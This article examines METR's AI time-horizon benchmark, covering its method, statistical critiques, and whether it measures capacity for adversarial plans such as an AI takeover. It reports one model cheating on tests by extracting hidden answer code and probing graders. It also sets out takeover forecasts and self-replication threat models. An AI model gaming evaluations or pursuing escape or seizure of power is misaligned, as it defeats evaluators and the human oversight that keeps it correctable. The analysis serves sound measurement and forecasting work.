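# Do AI time-horizon benchmarks measure the capacity for adversarial, open-world plans?

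## What is an AI time horizon, and what kind of plan is it being compared with?

A time horizon measures an AI system's ability by how long the tasks it can finish would take a skilled person. A system with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its chart of time horizons against release dates soon became standard evidence in arguments about how fast AI is improving.

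Some of those arguments concern office work or software, while others concern whether an AI system could carry out a long plan that people would resist, up to and including a seizure of power. The tasks behind the chart are mostly software tasks with a stated goal and an automatic test of success, so it is far from obvious that a horizon measured on them is good evidence about an AI's ability to carry out such a plan. Judging this requires knowing how METR calculates the horizon.

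### How METR calculates a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, crediting the basic idea to an earlier proposal by Ngo. They wanted a scale that could measure both GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and the systems of 2025. Ordinary benchmarks cannot do this because the old systems score zero on any test hard enough for the new ones. A test easy enough for the old systems becomes saturated, meaning that the new ones solve so much of it that it no longer distinguishes between them.

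Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks. Of these, 97 are software tasks from a benchmark called HCAST that take people between one minute and 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours. The other 66 are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One task of about an hour is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, after working out the conversion rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to rewrite part of a program that simulates share trading so that it runs 30 times faster.

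METR then pays people to do the tasks and times them. The 2025 study used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, by professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, a kind of average that keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. The researchers had no timings for 21 tasks, so they estimated the human times themselves.

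Next, the AI systems try the same tasks. METR connects each model to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and feeds the results of its actions back to it. Each model attempts every task several times, about eight in the 2025 study and six under the current procedure. METR counts each run as a success or a failure, and on tasks with a graded score, a run succeeds if it meets a threshold set at human performance.

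The last step is to fit a curve. For each AI system METR estimates the chance of success on a task from the task's human time:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here t is the human time of the task, and h and β are numbers fitted to the system's record. When t equals h the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from five minutes to ten is supposed to lower the odds of success by the same factor as going from five hours to ten. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, disputes this assumption for part of the range. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80 per cent horizon, which is h divided by 4^(1/β).

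An example with invented data shows the procedure at work. Suppose a system makes six attempts at each of five tasks, with these results:

| Human time of the task | Successes out of six | Chance of success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 6 | 94% |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 79% |
| 64 minutes | 3 | 50% |
| 256 minutes (about 4¼ hours) | 2 | 21% |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | 0 | 6% |

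With natural logarithms and equal weight on every run, the best fit is β = 0.97 and h = 64 minutes, which is the 50 per cent horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is about 4.2 times shorter, or roughly 15 minutes. That ratio is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80 per cent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 per cent ones.

METR's own fit gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks. To get confidence intervals, METR uses bootstrapping, which means randomly resampling the task families, tasks and runs thousands of times, refitting the curve each time, and recording how much the estimated time horizon changes.

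The method works only if human time predicts AI success, which is not guaranteed. On these tasks human time predicts success fairly well, with its logarithm accounting for about 80 per cent of the variation in average success rates across tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) attributes this to AI agents having more trouble stringing many actions together than with the knowledge or skill that any single step requires. The failures that Kwa and colleagues examined fit this explanation. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed in 12 of 31 failed runs, and the later model o1 gave up too early in 16 of 32 failed runs.

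### Common misreadings

The hours in an AI time horizon are the time people take to do a task, used as a measure of its difficulty. A two-hour horizon doesn't measure how long the system runs, though people often take it to mean that the system can work unattended for two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error.

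An eight-hour horizon does not mean that a system can do a day's work in any occupation. METR's tasks come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score. Even within METR's suite, the 50 per cent success rate is an average over very uneven results. METR measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and found that, on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

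The people METR times are skilled but new to each task, like freelancers or new employees, rather than experienced insiders. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to make repairs to METR's own code than the staff who maintain it. AI agents' success on these repairs was in line with predictions based on the contractors' times. On similar code, a two-hour horizon would therefore correspond to about 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's work.

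METR also restricts what counts as one task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would keep a person busy for a thousand hours, but METR treats them as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A thousand mathematicians could finish them in an hour, and a system that can solve one such problem needs no further ability to solve the rest. Searching an enormous text for a few hidden facts is similar, because the searcher can split the text into pieces. METR's model of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. METR intends task length to reflect how much later work depends on earlier work, rather than the total amount of work.

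### The figures from 2019 to late 2026

Kwa and colleagues gave GPT-2 a 50 per cent horizon of two seconds. The figure for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, was about 110 minutes. Over the whole period, the horizon of the best models doubled every 207 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The researchers trust this rate more than any single horizon, because if the suite contains tasks that are unusually easy for AI at a given human length, all the models' horizons rise together and the doubling time hardly changes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reached a similar conclusion after allowing for uncertainty in the human times.

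In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. It has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the others. The new suite changed the measured time horizons of existing models. GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. Because early models scored lower and recent ones higher, the trend since 2023 became steeper, with time horizons doubling every 131 days (interval 107 to 161) compared with every 165 days on the old suite.

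The table below shows some of the horizons on the new suite. The entry for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), which Cotra wrote soon after joining METR. The other entries predate a March 2026 correction to the fitting procedure, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026).

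| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
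| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The upper end of the interval is less than twice the estimate for o3 but more than five times the estimate for Opus 4.6. Cotra does not take the Opus 4.6 figure literally, and she attributes the wide interval to a nearly saturated suite. The invented example shows why this happens. If that system had solved the four shorter tasks every time and the 17-hour task in three of six runs, its horizon would have depended on the 17-hour task alone, and any peculiarity of that task would have directly affected the result.

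When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

A month later the suite failed to give a usable figure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Metavert reports a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 hours if runs with cheating are discarded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. The choice between them depends mostly on whether getting round the rules of a test is a failure to do the task or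 a display of ability, rather than on statistics. Someone worried about an AI system acting against its overseers might well care about that ability.

The newest measurements come from another suite, with much longer tasks, that METR introduced in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). On that suite, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The exact level is uncertain because most of the human times are again estimates, but the horizon on well-specified software tasks has clearly grown, from minutes to days in under four years.

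### Adversarial open-world plans

An adversarial open-world plan is a course of action in an unrestricted setting, with incomplete information and other agents trying to stop it. Examples include a coup, an accounting fraud that has to go undetected through years of audits, and the running of a spy network. "Open-world" means that nobody has fixed in advance which moves are available or which facts will matter. Chess is adversarial but closed, since the rules define every legal move and both players see the whole board. A solo crossing of Antarctica is open-world but has no opponents.

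They differ from a typical task in METR's suite on five points.

| | Benchmark task | Adversarial open-world plan |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goal | The instructions state what counts as finished | The final aim may be plain, but the planner has to work out which intermediate aims would serve it, and revise them |
| Visible state | The files, tools and data that the task needs are in the working environment | Much of what matters is secret, or depends on what other people intend |
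| Chance to retry | The agent can test and repair its work, and a failed run costs it nothing | A failed move can expose the plan and close off other moves |
| Presence of opponents | Almost none | People look for the plan and change their behaviour when they find signs of it |
| Immediate test of success | A program scores the result | Success may stay uncertain for months, and opponents can fake the signs of it |

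The benchmark tasks are a little less clear-cut than the table suggests, because they involve some hidden information and some uncertainty about whether the work is good enough. The data-conversion task requires the agent to infer unstated rules, and any serious debugging starts with a fault whose cause is unknown. METR can check success immediately, but the agent sometimes can't. In some tasks it never sees the test suite used to score its work, which is why GPT-5.6 Sol built exploits into its submissions to find out what the suite contained.

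The benchmark tests much less of an agent's ability to deal with opponents. Kwa and colleagues mention in a footnote that their results include five tasks in which the agent writes code that must be robust to an adversary, but these cover only a small part of what opposition involves. Writing code that withstands an attack is very different from carrying out a plan while investigators try to uncover it. Opposition is probably the most important of the five differences, because it makes the others worse. Opponents conceal information on purpose, and they use the warning from a failed attempt to prevent the next one.

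Much of a hostile plan would still consist of ordinary work. An AI system trying to copy itself to outside computers would have to write programs, configure servers and find flaws in software, and METR's suite measures such skills directly. A long time horizon on software tasks is evidence that a system could do this work, but weaker evidence that it could choose the right tasks, put them in a workable order and keep the plan going after someone noticed.

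### Why people ask about a takeover horizon

The measure's connection with takeover comes from its purpose. Kwa and colleagues open their paper by warning that capable systems might help develop weapons of mass destruction, or replicate and adapt outside human control. One of METR's aims, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), is better predictors of abilities that could lead to loss of control. Forecasters use the chart for related reasons. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, considers the time-horizon benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

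One way to estimate when an AI system could attempt to take power is to assume how long a task that would be, then assume the horizon keeps doubling until it reaches that length. For illustration, suppose a takeover is a task of one working year, or 2,000 hours. Starting from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, a system would need between five and six more doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would reach 2,000 hours in the summer of 2028. At the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues first measured, it would take until early 2030. So far, forecasts of this type have tended to give dates that are too late. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031, but the newest figures would bring that forward to about the middle of 2027.

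The weak point is the 2,000-hour figure. Nobody has timed people seizing power as METR times them debugging, and it is unclear what such a timing would measure. Fifty conspirators working for a week put in about the same number of hours as one working for a year, but under METR's rule only work that cannot be split up makes a task longer, so the two plans could have very different lengths. The figure also has to be a 50 per cent horizon, even though a failed attempt might rule out a second. And the calculation assumes that an hour of evading pursuers is about as hard for an AI system as an hour of repairing a program. METR's data cannot support that assumption because they include almost no tasks that involve evading pursuers.

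## How well does human working time measure difficulty within software?

If human working time were a poor measure of difficulty even within software, there would be little point in asking whether time horizons carry over to adversarial plans. Over the past year, statisticians, bloggers and METR staff have tested this measure, mostly with METR's published data.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

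In October 2026 Fithian and Drew Nguyen, statisticians at Berkeley, tested METR's assumption that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty, using the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1 and 26 AI systems. They used item-response theory, a set of methods familiar from standardized exams, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together from the record of right and wrong answers. Here the AI systems take the place of the students. The fuller of their two models is:

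log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·θ, where θ = f(log₂ t) + u + e

In this formula, p is a system's chance of success on a task, α is the system's ability, θ is the task's difficulty, and β is a positive number that all the systems share. The difficulty has three parts. The first, f(log₂ t), is the difficulty expected from the human time t. The second, u, adjusts for the task's family, and the third, e, captures what is specific to the task. METR in effect makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian made it a spline, a flexible curve built from short smooth pieces, and required that it never decrease.

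The best-fitting curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes people 25 minutes is, on average, barely harder for an AI system than one that takes them 3 minutes.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope on the original suite at about 0.6, which means that each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. At that slope, a system with a horizon ten times longer has about seven times the odds of success on any given task, enough to turn a 50 per cent chance into 88 per cent. METR's straight line implies that this is equally true whether the horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 or from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On Nguyen and Fithian's curve, the first rise takes far less extra ability than the second.

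To check their models, they hid about a fifth of the task families at a time, fitted the curves to the rest, and predicted the hidden results. Both models did better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from systems in the middle of METR's chart, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes (roughly the GPT-4 generation), and some of those horizons moved outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest systems the straight line and the spline nearly coincide, so the flat stretch has little effect on recent horizons.

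Nguyen and Fithian do not explain the flat stretch. One possible cause is that people spend time on things unrelated to the difficulty of the work. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The writer Nathan Witkin quotes this finding in Transformer as evidence against the graph.

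Thomas Kwa, the lead author of the original study, had already conceded part of the statistical point in a January 2026 note for METR, where he wrote that a spline would be better than the logistic curve. METR had kept the logistic curve because it was easy to understand and the suite had too few tasks to fit a much more complex one. In METR's research note on modelling, Alexander Barry fitted a separate spline to each AI system, and these predicted no better than the logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian probably succeeded because they fitted a single shape to all 26 systems at once.

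### What the diagnostic plots test

Nguyen and Fithian's broader concern is construct validity, meaning whether a horizon on METR's suite measures the software skill that people take it to measure. They list several conditions for this. The tasks must represent real ones, and one number for a system's ability and another for a task's difficulty must be enough to describe the results. Human time must mean the same thing from task to task, and METR must have measured it well. Human time must also predict difficulty for AI, and equal steps in it must correspond to equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian test only these last two conditions and assume the others. Most of the critics' complaints are about the assumed conditions.

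The main diagnostic plot shows estimated difficulty against human time for each of the 228 tasks. If the points rise steeply relative to their scatter, human time predicts difficulty well. If the slope changes, doubling the human time corresponds to different increases in difficulty at different task lengths. In METR's suite, human time predicts difficulty well overall but poorly for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes.

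The other plot shows the chance of success over successive AI releases, with one curve for each of seven task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours. The curves for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks are close together, so a system with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon have similar chances of success at every task length.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability scores, the α in their formula, against release dates. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons do. METR's chart thus seems to be a good record of general ability on the suite, even where the minutes on its axis are misleading. If so, it is more useful for tracking the trend than for judging what a system can do with a task of a given length.

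### Errors in the human times

In Transformer, Witkin mainly disputes the assumption that METR measured human time well. METR recruited people mostly through its employees' professional contacts. About 140 people made 563 attempts at the HCAST tasks, and Witkin calculates that the original study had around three successful timings per task. METR paid $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, but only the fastest person on each task got the speed bonus, so most people could earn more by working slowly. Some worked outside their specialty. Witkin also cites the 5- to 18-fold speed advantage of METR's maintainers over contractors, and concludes that the recorded times are too long, which makes the horizons too high.

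Paying people by the hour is a weakness in a study of speed, but Witkin doesn't compare them with people paid a fixed fee, so the size of the effect is unknown. The maintainers' advantage is harder to interpret, since they were faster largely because they knew the code, and an AI system new to the code doesn't know it either.

METR did not comment on Witkin's article before publication, but Kwa's note for METR discusses some of the same issues, though not hourly pay. Kwa agrees that top engineers would be faster than METR's contractors and that other reasonable conventions could change time horizons by more than 25%. He thinks it matters most to apply one convention consistently.

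Leaving failed attempts out of the human times causes an error in the opposite direction. If someone gives up after six hours, the task would have taken them longer than that, so leaving out their attempt makes the task look shorter than it is. In the November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler found that counting failed attempts raises AI horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. According to Kwa, METR left failed attempts out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. The right correction is therefore probably smaller.

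Even without bias, the human times are noisy. Barry estimates in METR's research note that 80 per cent of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as exact. When ErnestScribbler added the uncertainty, the intervals widened by only 14 per cent, presumably because random errors on many tasks largely cancel out. Witkin had expected the uncertainty to swamp the results.

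Errors in the same direction do not cancel out. ErnestScribbler calculates that a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. With that error alone, the true value of a measured five-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 2 to 11.5 hours.

The growth rate of the horizons is much more reliable than their lengths, because an error shared by all the tasks changes every horizon by the same factor. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis.

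Witkin responds that the errors are unlikely to be uniform. A specialist may save little time on a short task but a lot on a long one. If so, METR has overstated the length of long tasks more than that of short ones, and progress has been slower than the chart suggests.

By a rough calculation, Witkin's objection could halve the recent growth rate, but it would still leave rapid exponential growth. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the measured horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to about 12 hours, doubling every four and a half months. If the human times for short tasks are right but those for long tasks should be five times shorter, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 2.4 hours and the doubling time becomes six and a half months. If the times for long tasks should be 18 times shorter, the most extreme gap METR found between contractors and maintainers, the doubling time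 becomes about ten months.

Over a longer period the same error matters less. If the trend is measured from GPT-2's two seconds in 2019, correcting a fivefold overstatement at the top lengthens the doubling time only from about 5.8 months to 7. Kwa argues more generally that because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, even errors that grow with length have little effect on the long-run trend. He is less confident about the apparent acceleration in 2025. His colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that a consistent error in the guessed lengths of the longest tasks could create or hide a change of pace.

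ErnestScribbler identifies another bias that could affect the estimated doubling time, which would mean true growth is faster than estimated. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks took less time than they would have taken the people who did the easy ones. ErnestScribbler has asked for the data needed to test this, which METR has not released.

### Results that depend on a few tasks

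In December 2025 the blogger shash42 argued in *How to game the METR plot* that people were drawing huge conclusions from very little data. The leading systems of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and METR's suite at the time had only 14 tasks of that length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, succeeded on about 60 per cent of tasks between one and two hours long, but METR gave it a horizon of 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks between two and four hours long. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and shash42 suspects that Anthropic had avoided training its models to hack.

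A company could therefore raise its horizon by training on a few subjects, intentionally or not. METR had published descriptions of the tasks, and many in this range involved cybersecurity or machine learning, which AI companies were working on anyway. Kwa acknowledges a version of this problem in the note for METR. Any task that a program can grade can also be used for training, so it is hard to build a benchmark from such tasks without overestimating how well systems will do on real work.

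shash42 also argues that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve. As evidence, shash42 reproduced the trend from each system's overall score, without information about which tasks it had solved. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied in the comments on *How to game the METR plot* with a version that used straight lines in place of logistic curves, and the trend was still exponential. The employee argued that this happens because the lengths of METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and scores on them have risen at a steady rate. After this exchange, shash42 largely dropped the objection to the logistic curve.

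The employee's explanation does show how much depends on the choice of scale. Another commenter noted that o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 66, 70 and 75 per cent overall, while the horizon roughly tripled from o3 to Opus 4.5. Whether that nine-point rise is a modest gain or a threefold one depends on whether human time measures difficulty well. The evidence that it does is weaker without the very short tasks. When a commenter removed the tasks of 30 seconds or less, the share of variation in success that human time explains fell from 83 per cent to 51, although the slope hardly changed. A METR researcher answered that a narrower range of lengths always lowers this figure, and that METR had added the short tasks to widen the range. The statistical point is correct, but the longer tasks are the ones that matter for current systems, and human time leaves about half of the variation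 on those tasks unexplained.

Memorized answers could also inflate the scores. Witkin estimates that almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks in the original study were at some risk because the task or its solution was public. METR counts only 34 of the 228 tasks in the newer suite as public, and Barry recalculated the horizons without them. Most 50 per cent horizons changed by no more than 10 per cent. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7.

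Almost all of that drop came from the five machine-learning problems in RE-Bench. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0 to 50 per cent of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100 per cent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are genuine because Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimization problems in general. Even if there was no cheating, five tasks accounted for most of a five-hour difference.

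Barry also tested how far the Opus 4.6 result depends on METR's other choices:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| All runs on tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 h |
| Correction for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Public tasks left out | 7 h 11 min |
| Public tasks left out, with the correction for noise | 5 h 20 min |

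In the second row, turning failures into successes lowers the horizon, which seems paradoxical. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so when a system fails a few of them, the fitted curve becomes shallower and crosses 50 per cent at a longer task length. Noise in the recorded times also raises the horizon, because METR is likely to have overestimated the longest ones. Barry stresses that the correction for noise is very uncertain. Still, most of the reasonable alternatives he tried give recent systems shorter horizons than the published ones, and the lowest figure in the table is at the bottom of METR's confidence interval.

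METR's researchers do not claim that the individual figures are precise. One of the original authors told shash42 that the limited number and distribution of tasks was one of the main reasons people overrate the time horizon. When METR estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10 or 20 per cent ahead of the previous best.

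### The growth rate and the top of the scale

Kwa stands by the long-run trend, and the reanalyses support him. But the growth rate is robust only for a given definition of the horizon and a given mix of tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on LessWrong, defines the horizon as the longest task at which an AI system still succeeds more often than METR's human workers. Defined this way, the horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period. People also fail many of the long tasks, so a system can succeed more often than they do while still failing more than half the time.

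The mix of tasks affects the estimated doubling time most over short periods. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), changing the task suite left the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days, but cut the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), fitted four growth models to the newer data. All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts diverged sharply. METR's data can support the claim that horizons have doubled every several months, but they cannot show whether growth will speed up.

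The suite also has too few hard tasks. When Cotra wrote about Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once. A stronger system could show its advantage only by solving those 14 more reliably or by solving some of the other five. The November 2026 suite has longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues still warn in their title that abilities are "getting harder to measure".

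Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line for tasks longer than the 30 hours their data cover. If the line flattened again, a horizon could grow from a week to several months with little gain in ability, and if it steepened, the horizon could stall while systems kept improving. A method that assumes a straight line would miss either change. This matters for takeover forecasts because a 2,000-hour task is more than 60 times as long as any in the suite they analysed.

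They give a similar warning about other fields, and suspect that a measure other than human time might work better for rating robotics tasks. METR already drops a benchmark from its main comparison across fields if, for more than half the AI systems, doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by less than 28 per cent. It considers a time horizon meaningless when the relationship between task length and failure is that weak.

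## What happens to the horizon when work is messy and hard to grade?

The tasks in METR's suite are tidier than most paid work. To find out how much this helps AI systems, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that are common in real work and rare in benchmarks. They scored the messiness of each HCAST and RE-Bench task by counting how many of these features it had.

Some of the features concern the setting: resources may be limited, the environment may change while the agent works, or a mistake may be irreversible. Others concern information. The agent may have to look for facts that nobody has given it, face an unfamiliar situation, or work without any way to check its result. The feature closest to an opponent is whether something in the task exploits poor decisions, as a competitor would.

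METR's tasks averaged 3.2 points out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. The researchers thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. A coup or a long fraud would probably score at least as high, since the planner faces a changing environment, scarce information, mistakes that can't be undone and people ready to exploit them.

### Lower success but similar growth

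AI systems did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. But when Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier and a tidier group, success rates rose at similar speeds in both, with no sign of a plateau in the messier group.

Both findings make sense if messiness divides the horizon by a roughly constant factor. Suppose the horizon for some kind of messy work is a tenth of the horizon for tidy work. AI systems would then be far worse at the messy work at any one time. But a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so at 131 days per doubling, they would reach any given length of messy task only about 14 months after tidy tasks of the same length.

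Extending this reasoning to an adversarial plan is risky. Even in the messier group, no task scored above 8 points, so the comparison provides no evidence about work that would score 12 or 14. The score also weights all 16 features equally, but an intelligent opponent may well matter more than the other 15 combined.

The finding about growth is also old, since the newest systems in the study date from early 2025. AI companies have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model on tasks by strengthening behaviour that scores well. This is easiest where a program can check the answers. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, which are easy to check. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test whose set-up recent training has not targeted,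 but there was too little early data on that test to be confident. Epoch warns that work that is harder to verify may not have sped up as much. If so, the gap between tidy and messy work has grown since Kwa and colleagues measured it.

### Horizons for using a computer

In July 2025 METR applied its method to existing benchmarks in other fields, including mathematics, self-driving and visual computer use, in which an agent looks at a screen and operates the mouse and keyboard. According to Kwa's January 2026 note for METR, horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models had trouble perceiving what was on the screen. Kwa adds that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

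As with messiness, horizon lengths differed much more than their growth rates. METR found similar exponential growth in the other fields, although it estimated that the horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months. If horizons double every 131 days, a field whose horizon is 40 to 100 times shorter reaches the same length about two years later.

*OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a newer benchmark, allows a rough check on computer use. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original OSWorld. In one task, the agent files an expense claim on an outdated company website. It has to follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, and react to an email that arrives partway through and changes the claim. It also has to notice an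 inconsistency that only the user can resolve, and ask about it. A program plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6 per cent of these tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 levelled off near 13 per cent. On a cleaned-up version of the original OSWorld, Opus 4.8 scored 83.5 per cent, high enough that a reader might think AI had almost mastered desktop work.

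Its results on the longer tasks are much worse than we would expect from software horizons. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours on METR's suite. With the usual ratio between the two horizons, Opus 4.6's 80 per cent horizon would be two to three hours, so it should succeed at more than 80 per cent of software tasks lasting 1.6 hours.

Strict scoring accounts for some of the difference. XLANG Lab divided each task into an average of 27 checkpoints, and the 20.6 per cent counts only tasks that the agent completed in full. With partial credit, Opus 4.8 scored 54.8 per cent, which implies that it earned about 43 per cent of the available credit on the tasks it failed. Its typical failure therefore involved much more than one missed detail.

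The two OSWorld results also allow a crude estimate of a computer-use horizon. A logistic curve through 83.5 per cent at two minutes and 20.6 per cent at 1.6 hours crosses 50 per cent at about 17 minutes. Opus 4.6's 12-hour software horizon is more than 40 times as long, so the gap that METR found in 2025 may not have closed. The estimate deserves little weight because it combines two benchmarks with different scoring rules and assumes that every task in each had the median length.

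It also assumes that the time a task takes people is a good guide to its difficulty, which is less true here than in METR's suite. XLANG Lab found that tasks people find easy are often hard for agents, and concluded that progress on time horizons carries over only partially. Length still mattered, since the completion rate fell almost to zero on the longest tasks. But the agents failed mostly for reasons that human time doesn't reflect well. They forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task and guessed when they should have asked the user. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes.

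These weaknesses were worst when the agent had to infer something it could not see and keep track of it as circumstances changed. Someone running a secret plan has to do this constantly. The benchmark's surprises are harmless, such as a late email from a colleague, and nobody in it is trying to mislead the agent.

### Passing tests and being fit to use

A program can check whether software passes its tests. Before the people who maintain a project accept, or merge, new code, they also consider whether it covers cases the tests leave out, whether others can understand it, and whether it will cause trouble later. Judging work this way is called holistic grading.

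In August 2025 METR compared the two kinds of grading on 18 real tasks from open-source projects. Code written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' own tests on 38 per cent of them, but METR judged none of it ready to merge. The passing code needed an average of 26 minutes more human work, about a third of the time a person would have taken to do the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so this result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

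More recent agents do better. In March 2026, according to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to well-known open-source software. That is a large improvement over none being acceptable, though the tasks and graders were different. METR also notes that the agents might do better with more careful prompting or human feedback. Human programmers usually get to revise code that a maintainer rejects.

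The March result affects how to read an earlier finding by Kwa and colleagues, who used SWE-bench Verified to test whether their trend held on real software problems. Horizons on that benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for the models of 2024. The benchmark's makers had chosen problems that a program could check, so the 70-day figure shows only how fast models improved at passing those checks. It doesn't establish that the trend was at least as fast on realistic work.

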